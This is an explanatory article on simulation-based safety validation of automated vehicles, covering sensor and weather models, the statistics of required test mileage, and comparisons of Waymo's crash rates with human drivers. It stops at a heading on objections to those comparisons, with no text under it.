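# Simulation-based validation of automated driving: test mileage, sensor and weather models, and the limits of simulated evidence

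## What has to be shown, and what a driving simulator contains

An automated vehicle does all the driving under conditions its developer sets, and nobody on board has to watch the road. Robotaxis are the best-known example. Before releasing one, a developer has to give regulators and the public reason to believe it is safe. The evidence comes from public roads, closed test tracks and simulation. In simulation, the driving software runs in a computer model of roads, traffic, weather and sensors. Engineers can repeat the same near-collision thousands of times overnight, changing it slightly each time, without putting anyone at risk. How much they learn depends on how closely the model matches real driving conditions.

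### The argument for simulated testing

Engineering papers on simulation-based validation tend to open with the same argument. Developers have to show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare per mile that showing this on the road would take more miles than anyone can drive before release, so most of the testing has to happen in simulation. Because the driving software perceives its surroundings only through sensors, developers must first validate the simulated sensors and the noise model, which adds the errors a real sensor makes in rain, fog or glare.

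*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, puts the necessary road distance at hundreds of millions of kilometres. It adds that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures the testers hope to find. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* (Schütt and colleagues) puts the distance above six billion kilometres and holds that any change to the system means repeating all the testing. Each step of the argument needs its own evidence, and the following sections test the steps one by one, starting with the mileage.

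### Who drives, and where

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to level 2 a person drives, even if the car steers and brakes at the same time, because that person still has to watch the road and step in. From level 3 upwards the system performs the whole "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination. The level depends on the feature in use, so one car can drive at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at level 2 an hour later.

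Levels 3 and 4 differ in who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. At level 3, a person does. That person doesn't have to watch the road, but must be ready to drive when the system issues a request or when something has plainly gone wrong with the car, such as a burst tyre. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by SAE and the international standards body ISO, gives the example of a level 3 system for freeway traffic jams that comes upon a crash scene and issues a request. The user then takes the wheel and drives around the scene. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

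At level 4 nobody has to respond to a request to take over. The system itself must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, for instance by switching on the hazard lights and parking on the shoulder. Tests of a level 3 vehicle therefore have to cover the handover to a person who may have been reading, and tests of a level 4 vehicle have to cover how it reaches a stable stop on its own.

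The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the developer designed the system to drive. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the UN's new draft rules on automated driving require manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. This description largely determines what a simulator has to contain. If the domain excludes heavy rain, the simulator doesn't need to model a long drive through it accurately, but it still needs enough rain to check that the vehicle detects the limit and stops in time.

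An automation level is a statement of design, and nobody can measure it. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the previous edition of the taxonomy, notes that observation does not provide the information needed to assign one. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, describes the level and the operational design domain together as a promise from the developer to the public. The level and domain do not show whether the vehicle performs as promised, or how often it crashes while doing so.

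### Safer than which driver, and in what respect

European Union approval rules for fully automated vehicles forbid "unreasonable risk". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines this as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. The definition specifies the place and kind of trip to compare, but not which human driver to use as the benchmark.

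One possible benchmark is the average driver, whose crash rate is all crashes divided by all miles. That average includes drunk and bad drivers. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised vehicle to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, the standard the law also applies to human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A government announcement on Wired-Gov, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), describes this as a higher bar than the average driver. It is also harder to quantify, because crash databases do not sort drivers into careful and careless. An estimate for the careful driver generally has to come from a model of how such a person would respond.

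The choice of baseline can greatly change how safe a system appears. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) examines the published figures for FSD (Supervised), Tesla's level 2 system, which put it at about 7 times safer than the average driver. That average includes many older cars without safety technology, and adjusting for this reduces the factor to 1.7. FSD (Supervised) is below level 3 and so is not classed as an automated vehicle, but the baseline affects comparisons for automated vehicles in the same way.

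The evidence needed also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, publishes benchmark crash rates for human drivers in the areas where it operates. These are 0.23 crashes per million miles with a serious injury or worse, and 3.91 with any reported injury. Crashes with any reported injury are 17 times as common, so a fleet can gather evidence on them much sooner. That evidence does not necessarily apply to deaths, because a vehicle may avoid many low-speed collisions and still do no better in rare fatal crashes. The any-injury benchmark also varies by city, at 2.03 in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

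### From sensor to brake

An automated vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h along a wet street at dusk when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans 30 metres ahead.

Three kinds of sensor may detect the pedestrian. A camera records the brightness and colour of the light reaching each pixel. It is the only one of the three that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but a single image does not directly measure distance, and at dusk there is less light to work with. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, which gives an object's distance and, from the shift in frequency, the speed at which it approaches or recedes. Rain affects radar comparatively little, but radar captures shapes only coarsely.

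Lidar sends out narrow beams of near-infrared laser light. Most types measure how long the light takes to return, then calculate the distance by multiplying that delay by the speed of light and dividing by two. Light from an object 60 metres away returns after 0.4 millionths of a second. One sweep of the surroundings gives a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points that traces the outlines of objects precisely. Raindrops and fog scatter the light on its way out and back.

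Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, including a pedestrian 30 metres ahead walking from right to left. Localisation software estimates the vehicle's position. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds; the pedestrian will probably keep walking but may freeze. Planning software computes a path and a speed, in this case hard braking within the lane, and control software converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second.

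At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 14 metres each second and needs about 16 metres to stop under firm braking (6 metres per second squared). If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, that leaves 14 metres, or about one second, for everything that must happen before the brakes take effect. If rain weakens the lidar signal so much that perception registers the pedestrian half a second late, half of that time is lost, even if planning and control work perfectly.

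Lambertenghi and colleagues describe end-to-end designs, in which a learned model replaces some or all of these separate stages and maps sensor data to driving decisions or commands. A fully end-to-end system does not take a list of objects as input, so a simulator must generate sensor data to test it.

### The parts of a simulator

A simulator replaces the world around the software with models. One model represents the road, buildings, signs, weather and light, and others control the remaining road users. Sensor models compute what each camera, radar and lidar would output in that scene, and a vehicle dynamics model computes how the car moves when the software steers or brakes. An error in any of these models can make the result wrong. For example, if the tyre model has too much grip, the simulated car can stop short of a pedestrian whom the real car would hit.

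Many tests leave out the sensor models. *SimFusion* (2026) compares two versions of the same emergency-braking scenario. In the high-fidelity version, the software has to find obstacles in simulated lidar data, and the car moves according to rigid-body physics. In the low-fidelity version, the software receives the true positions of all objects, and the car follows a "kinematic bicycle model", which reduces it to two wheels that roll where they point. The simplified version runs much faster but may miss failures that depend on perception or physics. In the street at dusk, the software would know the pedestrian's position from the start, even in rain. Such a test can still show whether the planning software brakes when it should, given perfect knowledge, which is enough for some questions.

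Engineers also choose whether the simulated world reacts to the software. In replay, which the European Commission calls open-loop testing, they run the software on a recording, and nothing the software does alters what comes next. If the car that made the recording braked late and the new software brakes early, the recording still shows a pedestrian from the late-braking car's position. Replay therefore suits questions about perception, such as whether the software finds the pedestrian in a given frame.

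In closed-loop simulation, braking changes the car's next position, its next sensor data and perhaps a pedestrian's next step. Studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite found that offline and online tests can differ in which inputs cause failures. Closed-loop testing is closer to real driving, but the simulator has to produce views that no sensor recorded and reactions that nobody observed, and both need checking too.

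Engineers also name tests by how much of the real vehicle takes part. The European regulation defines the main types roughly as follows.

| Test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Driving software, on general-purpose computers | Vehicle, sensors and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Final hardware of one vehicle subsystem, with its final software | The signals going in and out, and the surroundings |
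| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole vehicle, on a test bed or test track | Some or all of the surroundings |

Real hardware reveals timing faults that a desktop computer may hide, but tests that use it cannot run faster than real time. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" do not specify which components are real. In one vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real lidar may scan a dummy in real rain. In another, a computer may insert a virtual pedestrian into the lidar's data. The brakes are real in both, but only the test with the dummy provides evidence about how the lidar performs in rain.

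### Verification and validation

The European Commission defines verification of a simulation model as determining how far the program complies with its own specification, including the mathematical models behind it. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use.

Suppose a programmer writes a lidar model in which a certain rainfall removes 1 per cent of the light per metre. Verification checks that the code removes 1 per cent per metre. Validation takes a real lidar into real rain to find out whether 1 per cent is right. It may also turn out that a steady loss is a poor description of rain, since a single drop close to the sensor can reflect enough light to register as an object. A program can pass every verification test and still have the weather wrong. (Engineers also speak of validating the automated vehicle, which means establishing that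 the vehicle is safe. Validating the simulator comes before that.)

The phrase about intended use matters because a lidar model accurate enough to test whether software finds a lorry at 20 metres may be useless for testing whether it finds a pedestrian in dark clothes at 80 metres. A simulator therefore has fidelity, meaning closeness of its output to reality, only in particular respects. The European regulation suggests comparing measures such as detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and the moment braking begins.

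The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it does harm. It creates false confidence when the simulator is more benign than reality, because real failures never show up in it, and false alarms when faults in the simulator lead engineers to spend time repairing sound software. A difference that is easy to see may cause neither. The same survey compares a camera recording with a similar simulation and marks differences in the image's overall look, the vehicle, the road markings and the road users, but it takes a separate investigation to find out whether any of them would change the driving.

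Such investigations are rarer than comparisons of images or point clouds. Only 61 of the 235 studies measure more than one of sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Measuring more than one does not by itself show that a particular flaw in a simulated sensor changes whether the vehicle passes the test.

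## Statistical theory: how many test miles the claim requires

Road tests alone would have to cover from under two million to more than two hundred billion miles to show that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. The number depends on the kind of crash, the strength of the claim and what the developer already knows about the vehicle.

### Driving without a crash

The simplest calculation treats crashes as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen at random. It assumes that the vehicle has a fixed failure rate, λ crashes per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. Over n miles the expected number of crashes is λn, and the probability of exactly k crashes is

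P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λn), the chance of covering n miles with no crash. A vehicle that averages one crash per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of covering one million miles without a crash and a 5 per cent chance of covering three million.

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the failure rate is no higher than some benchmark. If the true rate were at the benchmark or above it, a long run without a crash would be unlikely. The developer picks a distance at which that chance is no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting e^(−rate × n) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

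n = −ln(1 − C) / rate

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its crash rate is below the benchmark, a vehicle has to drive about three times the benchmark's average distance between crashes without crashing. The multiplier is −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, used a near-identical formula that treats each mile as a separate trial. Their benchmarks were the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, 3.9 million without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year. It would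 therefore need 12.5 years for deaths, two months for injuries and one month for crashes. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

The feasibility of road testing therefore depends on which outcome is measured. For serious injuries, which fall in between, the formula gives 13 million miles at Waymo's benchmark of 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles. The confidence level matters much less. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would still require 64 million miles without a death, while 99 per cent would require 422 million.

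The 95 per cent confidence level means that a vehicle no safer than the benchmark would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that the vehicle has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. A vehicle as safe as the average human driver would fail 95 per cent of the time, so a death during the test is weak evidence that the vehicle is worse than a human driver. To have an even chance of passing, a vehicle would have to be about 4.3 times safer than the benchmark.

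### Measuring the rate, and proving an improvement

Real vehicles do crash, so Kalra and Paddock asked two harder questions. How far must a fleet drive to measure its failure rate to within 20 per cent? And how far must it drive to show that it is 20 per cent better than human drivers? Their results, with the years the imaginary fleet would need:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
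|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is at most the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate is 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The second row follows from the random variation in counts. If a fleet has x events, the random error in that count is about √x, so the relative error is about 1/√x. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 of these errors on each side. To get within 20 per cent, the fleet needs (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Halving the error to 10 per cent requires four times as many deaths, or 384, which take 35 billion miles.

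The third row is even harder to show because the fleet has to distinguish two similar rates. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a vehicle that is 20 per cent safer would cause about 99. A count of that size typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so the gap of 25 is just wide enough to detect reliably. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the same claim, but a test of that length has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement (its "power").

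The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement. If the vehicle is 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the imaginary fleet. If it halves the death rate, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, though the approximation is rough here because it rests on only about six deaths.

Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, which makes their result look more certain than it is. One study they cite estimates that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes are never reported to police, which would raise the human rates to 103 and 382 per 100 million miles. The human rate can also change during a long test, as the death rate did when it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 the year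 before, and Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports the agency's figure of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At that rate the failure-free distance would be 294 million miles instead of 275 million. The 2016 result still holds, but a fleet that took a decade to complete the test would face a different benchmark by the end.

### The approval trap

German crash figures lead to the same conclusion. In 2012 the Federal Statistical Office recorded 3,375 fatal crashes over 709 billion kilometres, or one for every 210 million kilometres. If an automated vehicle is about twice as safe as that, its developer would need to drive about 2.1 billion kilometres to have an even chance of proving at 95 per cent confidence that it is safer. The vehicle would probably have around five fatal crashes during the test. For comparison, Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test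 kilometres before it released one generation of its E-Class.

Motorways are among the easier roads to automate, but the required distance rises to 6.6 billion kilometres because human drivers have only one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres there. Schütt and colleagues give a similar figure of more than six billion kilometres, which would have to be driven again after any change.

A company may have built a vehicle that is safer than a human driver but have no affordable way to prove it, a problem engineers call the "approval trap". Ordinary cars avoid the trap because a licensed person drives them. Test drivers only have to confirm that such a person can control the car, and a fairly small set of example situations is enough for that. When there is no human driver, the test also has to cover driving ability.

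Developers can reduce the road testing required by releasing the system in small steps, for example in slow motorway traffic first, so that each approval covers few new conditions. They can also test fewer, carefully chosen situations, or move part of the testing into simulation. All three approaches require an argument that evidence from one setting holds in another.

### Where the model can fail

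The mileage figures rest on three assumptions: a constant failure rate, independent miles and unchanged software. None of them holds exactly.

The failure rate varies with place, season and weather, so 275 million miles in dry, sunny cities provide very little evidence about how a vehicle drives in snow. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of summer tests that have to predict the following winter. It still uses a constant rate as a first approximation, partly because a simple backup system, which stops the car when the main software fails, may dominate the overall rate and change little from month to month.

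Miles are not independent either, because conditions persist. If fog blinds the lidar in one mile, it will probably do so in the next. Deaths also cluster, because one crash can kill several people. Kalra and Paddock's rates count deaths rather than fatal crashes, so 275 million miles is somewhat too few even if the report's other assumptions hold.

In practice, software changes do the most to weaken reliability claims based on road miles, because developers update their vehicles frequently. Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), road miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and each new version needs some road testing of its own.

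Disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over from a test car, have tended to become rarer over the years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, and the models predicted future disengagements well enough to help plan further tests. In their 2020 paper, however, Zhao and colleagues argue against using such a trend to show safety, for two reasons. First, disengagements depend on the safety driver as well as the car, and a driver who has come to trust the system may step in too late or not at all. Second, a single update can make the software worse even if it has generally improved, and the trend would not reveal this until the next failure. A safety prediction has to cover the newest version, which has the least data.

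### Counting what the developer already knows

The classical calculation ignores prior evidence, so it requires the same mileage whether the developer has spent ten years on simulation and track tests or none. Bayesian inference includes such evidence in a "prior", a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get a "posterior". But a fleet with few or no crashes produces too little data to correct a bad prior, so the answer depends on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify.

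Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to automated vehicles, avoids this problem by requiring the assessor to state only the beliefs that evidence supports. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the claim that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

The paper's main example assumes two beliefs. The first is that, with probability θ, the vehicle has met an engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which is 100 times better than human drivers. The second is that no vehicle can do better than one death per million billion miles, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. The claim to be proved is only that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. If the test produces no deaths, the most pessimistic prior has two points. It places probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining probability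 just above the human rate, because a vehicle slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of unsafe vehicle to detect by driving.

Writing ε for the goal and p for the human death rate, the confidence after n death-free miles is very nearly

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this equal to C and solving gives

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

With θ = 90 per cent and C = 95 per cent, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. With θ = 10 per cent, n is 476 million miles, well above the classical figure. The two methods agree when θ is about one half. At θ = 95 per cent, n is zero, because an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure that the vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver must be at least 95 per cent sure that it is as safe as a human driver.

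The method shortens the road test only as far as other evidence supports θ, and a θ of 90 per cent is a strong belief about a vehicle that has not yet driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues name several possible sources of evidence: simulation, formal checks of a simple backup system that does not depend on machine learning, and the record of earlier systems that passed similar checks. Failure-free driving in simulation raises θ, but only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator. If the simulated rain never hides a pedestrian from the lidar, the assessor will learn nothing about real rain from a billion miles driven in it. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and more than 20 million on public roads. If simulated miles counted the same as road miles, Waymo's would nearly meet the largest mileage requirement in Kalra and Paddock's table, but their value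 as evidence depends on the validation of the simulator.

Crashes can undo the saving. If one person dies during the test, the same theorem raises the total from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor allowed that a vehicle that met the goal might be close to perfect. A death is almost impossible for such a vehicle, so the pessimistic reading is that the vehicle never met the goal. With 43 deaths and a claim of being 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the method requires 79 billion miles, while a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 6.4 billion. However far the vehicle drives, the method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

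### A new version of the software

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cases where a developer replaces a version that has a good record. The assessor must now also assign a probability φ that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles that its own approval required.

If φ is 100 per cent, the old version's whole record counts towards the new version, which needs no further miles. If φ is 99 per cent, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed. It needs more miles despite starting with more evidence because the assessor had a 90 per cent belief that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

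A second oddity is that, beyond a certain point, a longer death-free record for the old version increases the distance the new one must drive. An extremely good record makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and therefore that the new version, if it differs, is less safe.

One percentage point of doubt about an update thus requires 19 million miles of driving, nearly a year's worth for Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. Developers who update every few weeks cannot drive that far each time. They need strong evidence that an update has broken nothing, and much of it has to come from simulation, where they can test the new version in every situation that the old one handled. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated simulator tests and libraries of regression tests, which repeat old cases to catch new faults, as possible sources of this evidence. They add that no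 sound argument yet exists that every update is an improvement, and that making one may be infeasible.

### Scenarios instead of miles

Most developers no longer try to demonstrate safety by distance driven. They test in scenarios, short situations such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, and concentrate on the dangerous ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that scenario testing has much less statistical theory behind it than mileage testing. Nobody has a rigorous rule for when to stop testing. A developer can cover every category on a list of scenarios and still not know the chance of a crash on the next trip, because the list does not include how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

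One proposal is to measure the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios sampled as often as they occur in the operational design domain. A test that oversamples dangerous scenarios can still estimate this probability if the developer corrects for the oversampling, a technique called importance sampling. Both approaches require an estimate of how common each kind of scenario is, and that frequency changes with new roads and roadworks.

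Scenario tests do not always find faults faster than plain driving. The 2025 paper considers a vehicle with a single fault that can occur in only one category of scenario. If that category is rare on the road, a scenario test that gives every category equal time will usually find the fault sooner. If it is common, plain driving encounters it more often, while the scenario test spends most of its time on other categories. Finding many faults also does not guarantee much greater safety. In a study of IBM software, more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing them would hardly change the risk.

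The same paper suggests checking a simulator for this purpose by comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road, and accepting the simulator if the two very probably lie within a stated tolerance. In an invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the probability of agreement is 83 per cent, short of the required 95. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises it to 91 per cent. Only a better simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9 per cent, meets the requirement. More simulated runs reduce the random error in the simulated rate but not the simulator's bias.

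This works for near misses, but deaths are too rare. Five hundred road scenarios will almost certainly include no death, so a simulator that never produces one would match the road data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They leave combining the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physical models to later work, and they describe the choice of suitable priors for automated vehicles as an open problem. Two simulators can also have the same overall failure rate but produce quite different failures, so matching the rate does not replace checking the sensor and weather models.

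### What the test record leaves out

A cautious method can still give misleading results if the data are too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that checks the driving software's plans and either lets them through or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous plan through, but many logs record only that it failed, not how.

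The distinction between the two kinds of error doesn't matter until the monitor fails, but after one failure it can matter enormously. In one case, an assessor who knows the kind of failure needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence, a thousand times more than an assessor who treats all failures alike. Under weaker starting beliefs, no number of correct decisions is enough, because those beliefs allow for a good monitor that makes only one kind of error. If the other kind occurs, that possibility is permanently ruled out, and the most pessimistic prior leaves no other way for the monitor to be good. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that even a good monitor makes both kinds of error at some minimum rate.

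Salako and Muhammad also dropped the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing record without failures raises confidence at first and then lowers it, eventually towards zero. This happens because a long spell of easy conditions becomes a better explanation for a very long run of successes than a reliable monitor. For example, more dry miles will not raise confidence in a fleet that has already driven through a dry summer without trouble. Their results also hold only between significant software updates or changes of driving environment, unless the assessor uses an extended method like the one for new versions.

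One response, called "confidence bootstrapping", suits how companies release these vehicles. The company starts with a small fleet, whose limited mileage keeps the expected number of crashes low, and uses its safe record to justify a somewhat larger one. At each stage it claims safety only for the next stretch of driving, without first proving that the vehicle will be safe over billions of miles. Some of the evidence that road tests cannot supply before release therefore comes from driving after release, which involves passengers and other road users.

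## Crash records of deployed fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver in the vehicle. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's record is long enough to show that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes, including serious-injury crashes, than human drivers on the same city streets. It is too short to support the same conclusion about deaths. Waymo drove nearly all of those miles after it began carrying passengers.

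### The published rates

Waymo compares its crash rates with human benchmarks on a public website. The March 2026 edition covered 220.6 million rider-only miles and reported 0.01 serious-injury-or-worse crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.23. The latest edition runs to June 2026 and gives all rates per million miles.

| Location | Rider-only miles | Serious injury or worse: Waymo | Human benchmark | Any reported injury: Waymo | Human benchmark |
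|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

### Building the comparison

The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA under a federal rule, the Standing General Order. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was reportedly hurt, whether or not they were in its car. To identify serious crashes, Waymo requests the police report and counts a crash only if the police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury.

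The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Nationally, the human rates are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the crash rate would make them look almost twice as bad as they are.

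One of Waymo's two adjustments raises the any-injury benchmark by about 47 per cent, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Without the correction, that number would be about 510. Waymo does not apply this correction to the serious-injury benchmark.

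The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers in a city crash 6 times per million miles in the centre and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do 70 per cent of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark for them is 4.8. Waymo reweights the human rates in this way, using small map areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

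### Three crashes against 58

The published reduction in serious crashes is 95 per cent, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The March figures imply about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate, with 50 crashes expected, the Poisson probability of 3 or fewer would be about four in a billion billion.

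Waymo also gives exact Poisson confidence intervals, which remain valid for small counts. The upper limit is 8.8 expected crashes, because a fleet with that expected number would have 3 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The lower limit is 0.6, because a fleet with that expected number would have 3 or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a range of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is more than six times the top of that range, so the result would hold unless the benchmark were too high by at least that factor.

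Serious crashes can be too rare in a single city to test for a reduction. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over 8.6 million miles, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none. Injury crashes of any severity are common enough to test there, and Waymo (2026) reported a statistically significant reduction of 86 per cent after 5.4 million miles.

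The count of three may also rise as police reports arrive. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 about a speeding SUV that hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If the police recorded those injuries as incapacitating, the crash counts toward Waymo's total even though the Waymo was stopped.

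### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has also checked the comparison. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human side, whereas the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), removes from the automated side the crashes that a person would not have reported.

One analysis started with 977 incidents that all companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. It excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. The researchers read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

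Over 49.96 million driverless miles, the crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The driverless rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. For crashes with injuries, it was 81 per cent lower.

Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 3.48 for human drivers. The Waymo figure rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which gives an exact interval of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The result is therefore consistent with a crash rate anywhere from about one-eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo's later data for the city, covering 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

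Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging which crashes people would report is subjective. They counted every "maybe" against the automated cars and compared their answers with signs of police involvement in the federal reports. Those signs appeared in 68 per cent of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42 per cent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 per cent of those marked as not reportable. The study still depends on Waymo for its mileage data. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

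By both methods, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the human benchmarks differ widely. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's figure is corrected for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense streets. The IIHS figure has neither adjustment and covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have about 90 per cent fewer injury crashes by Waymo's method and about 76 per cent fewer by the IIHS method, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its exact size.

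### Objections to the comparison

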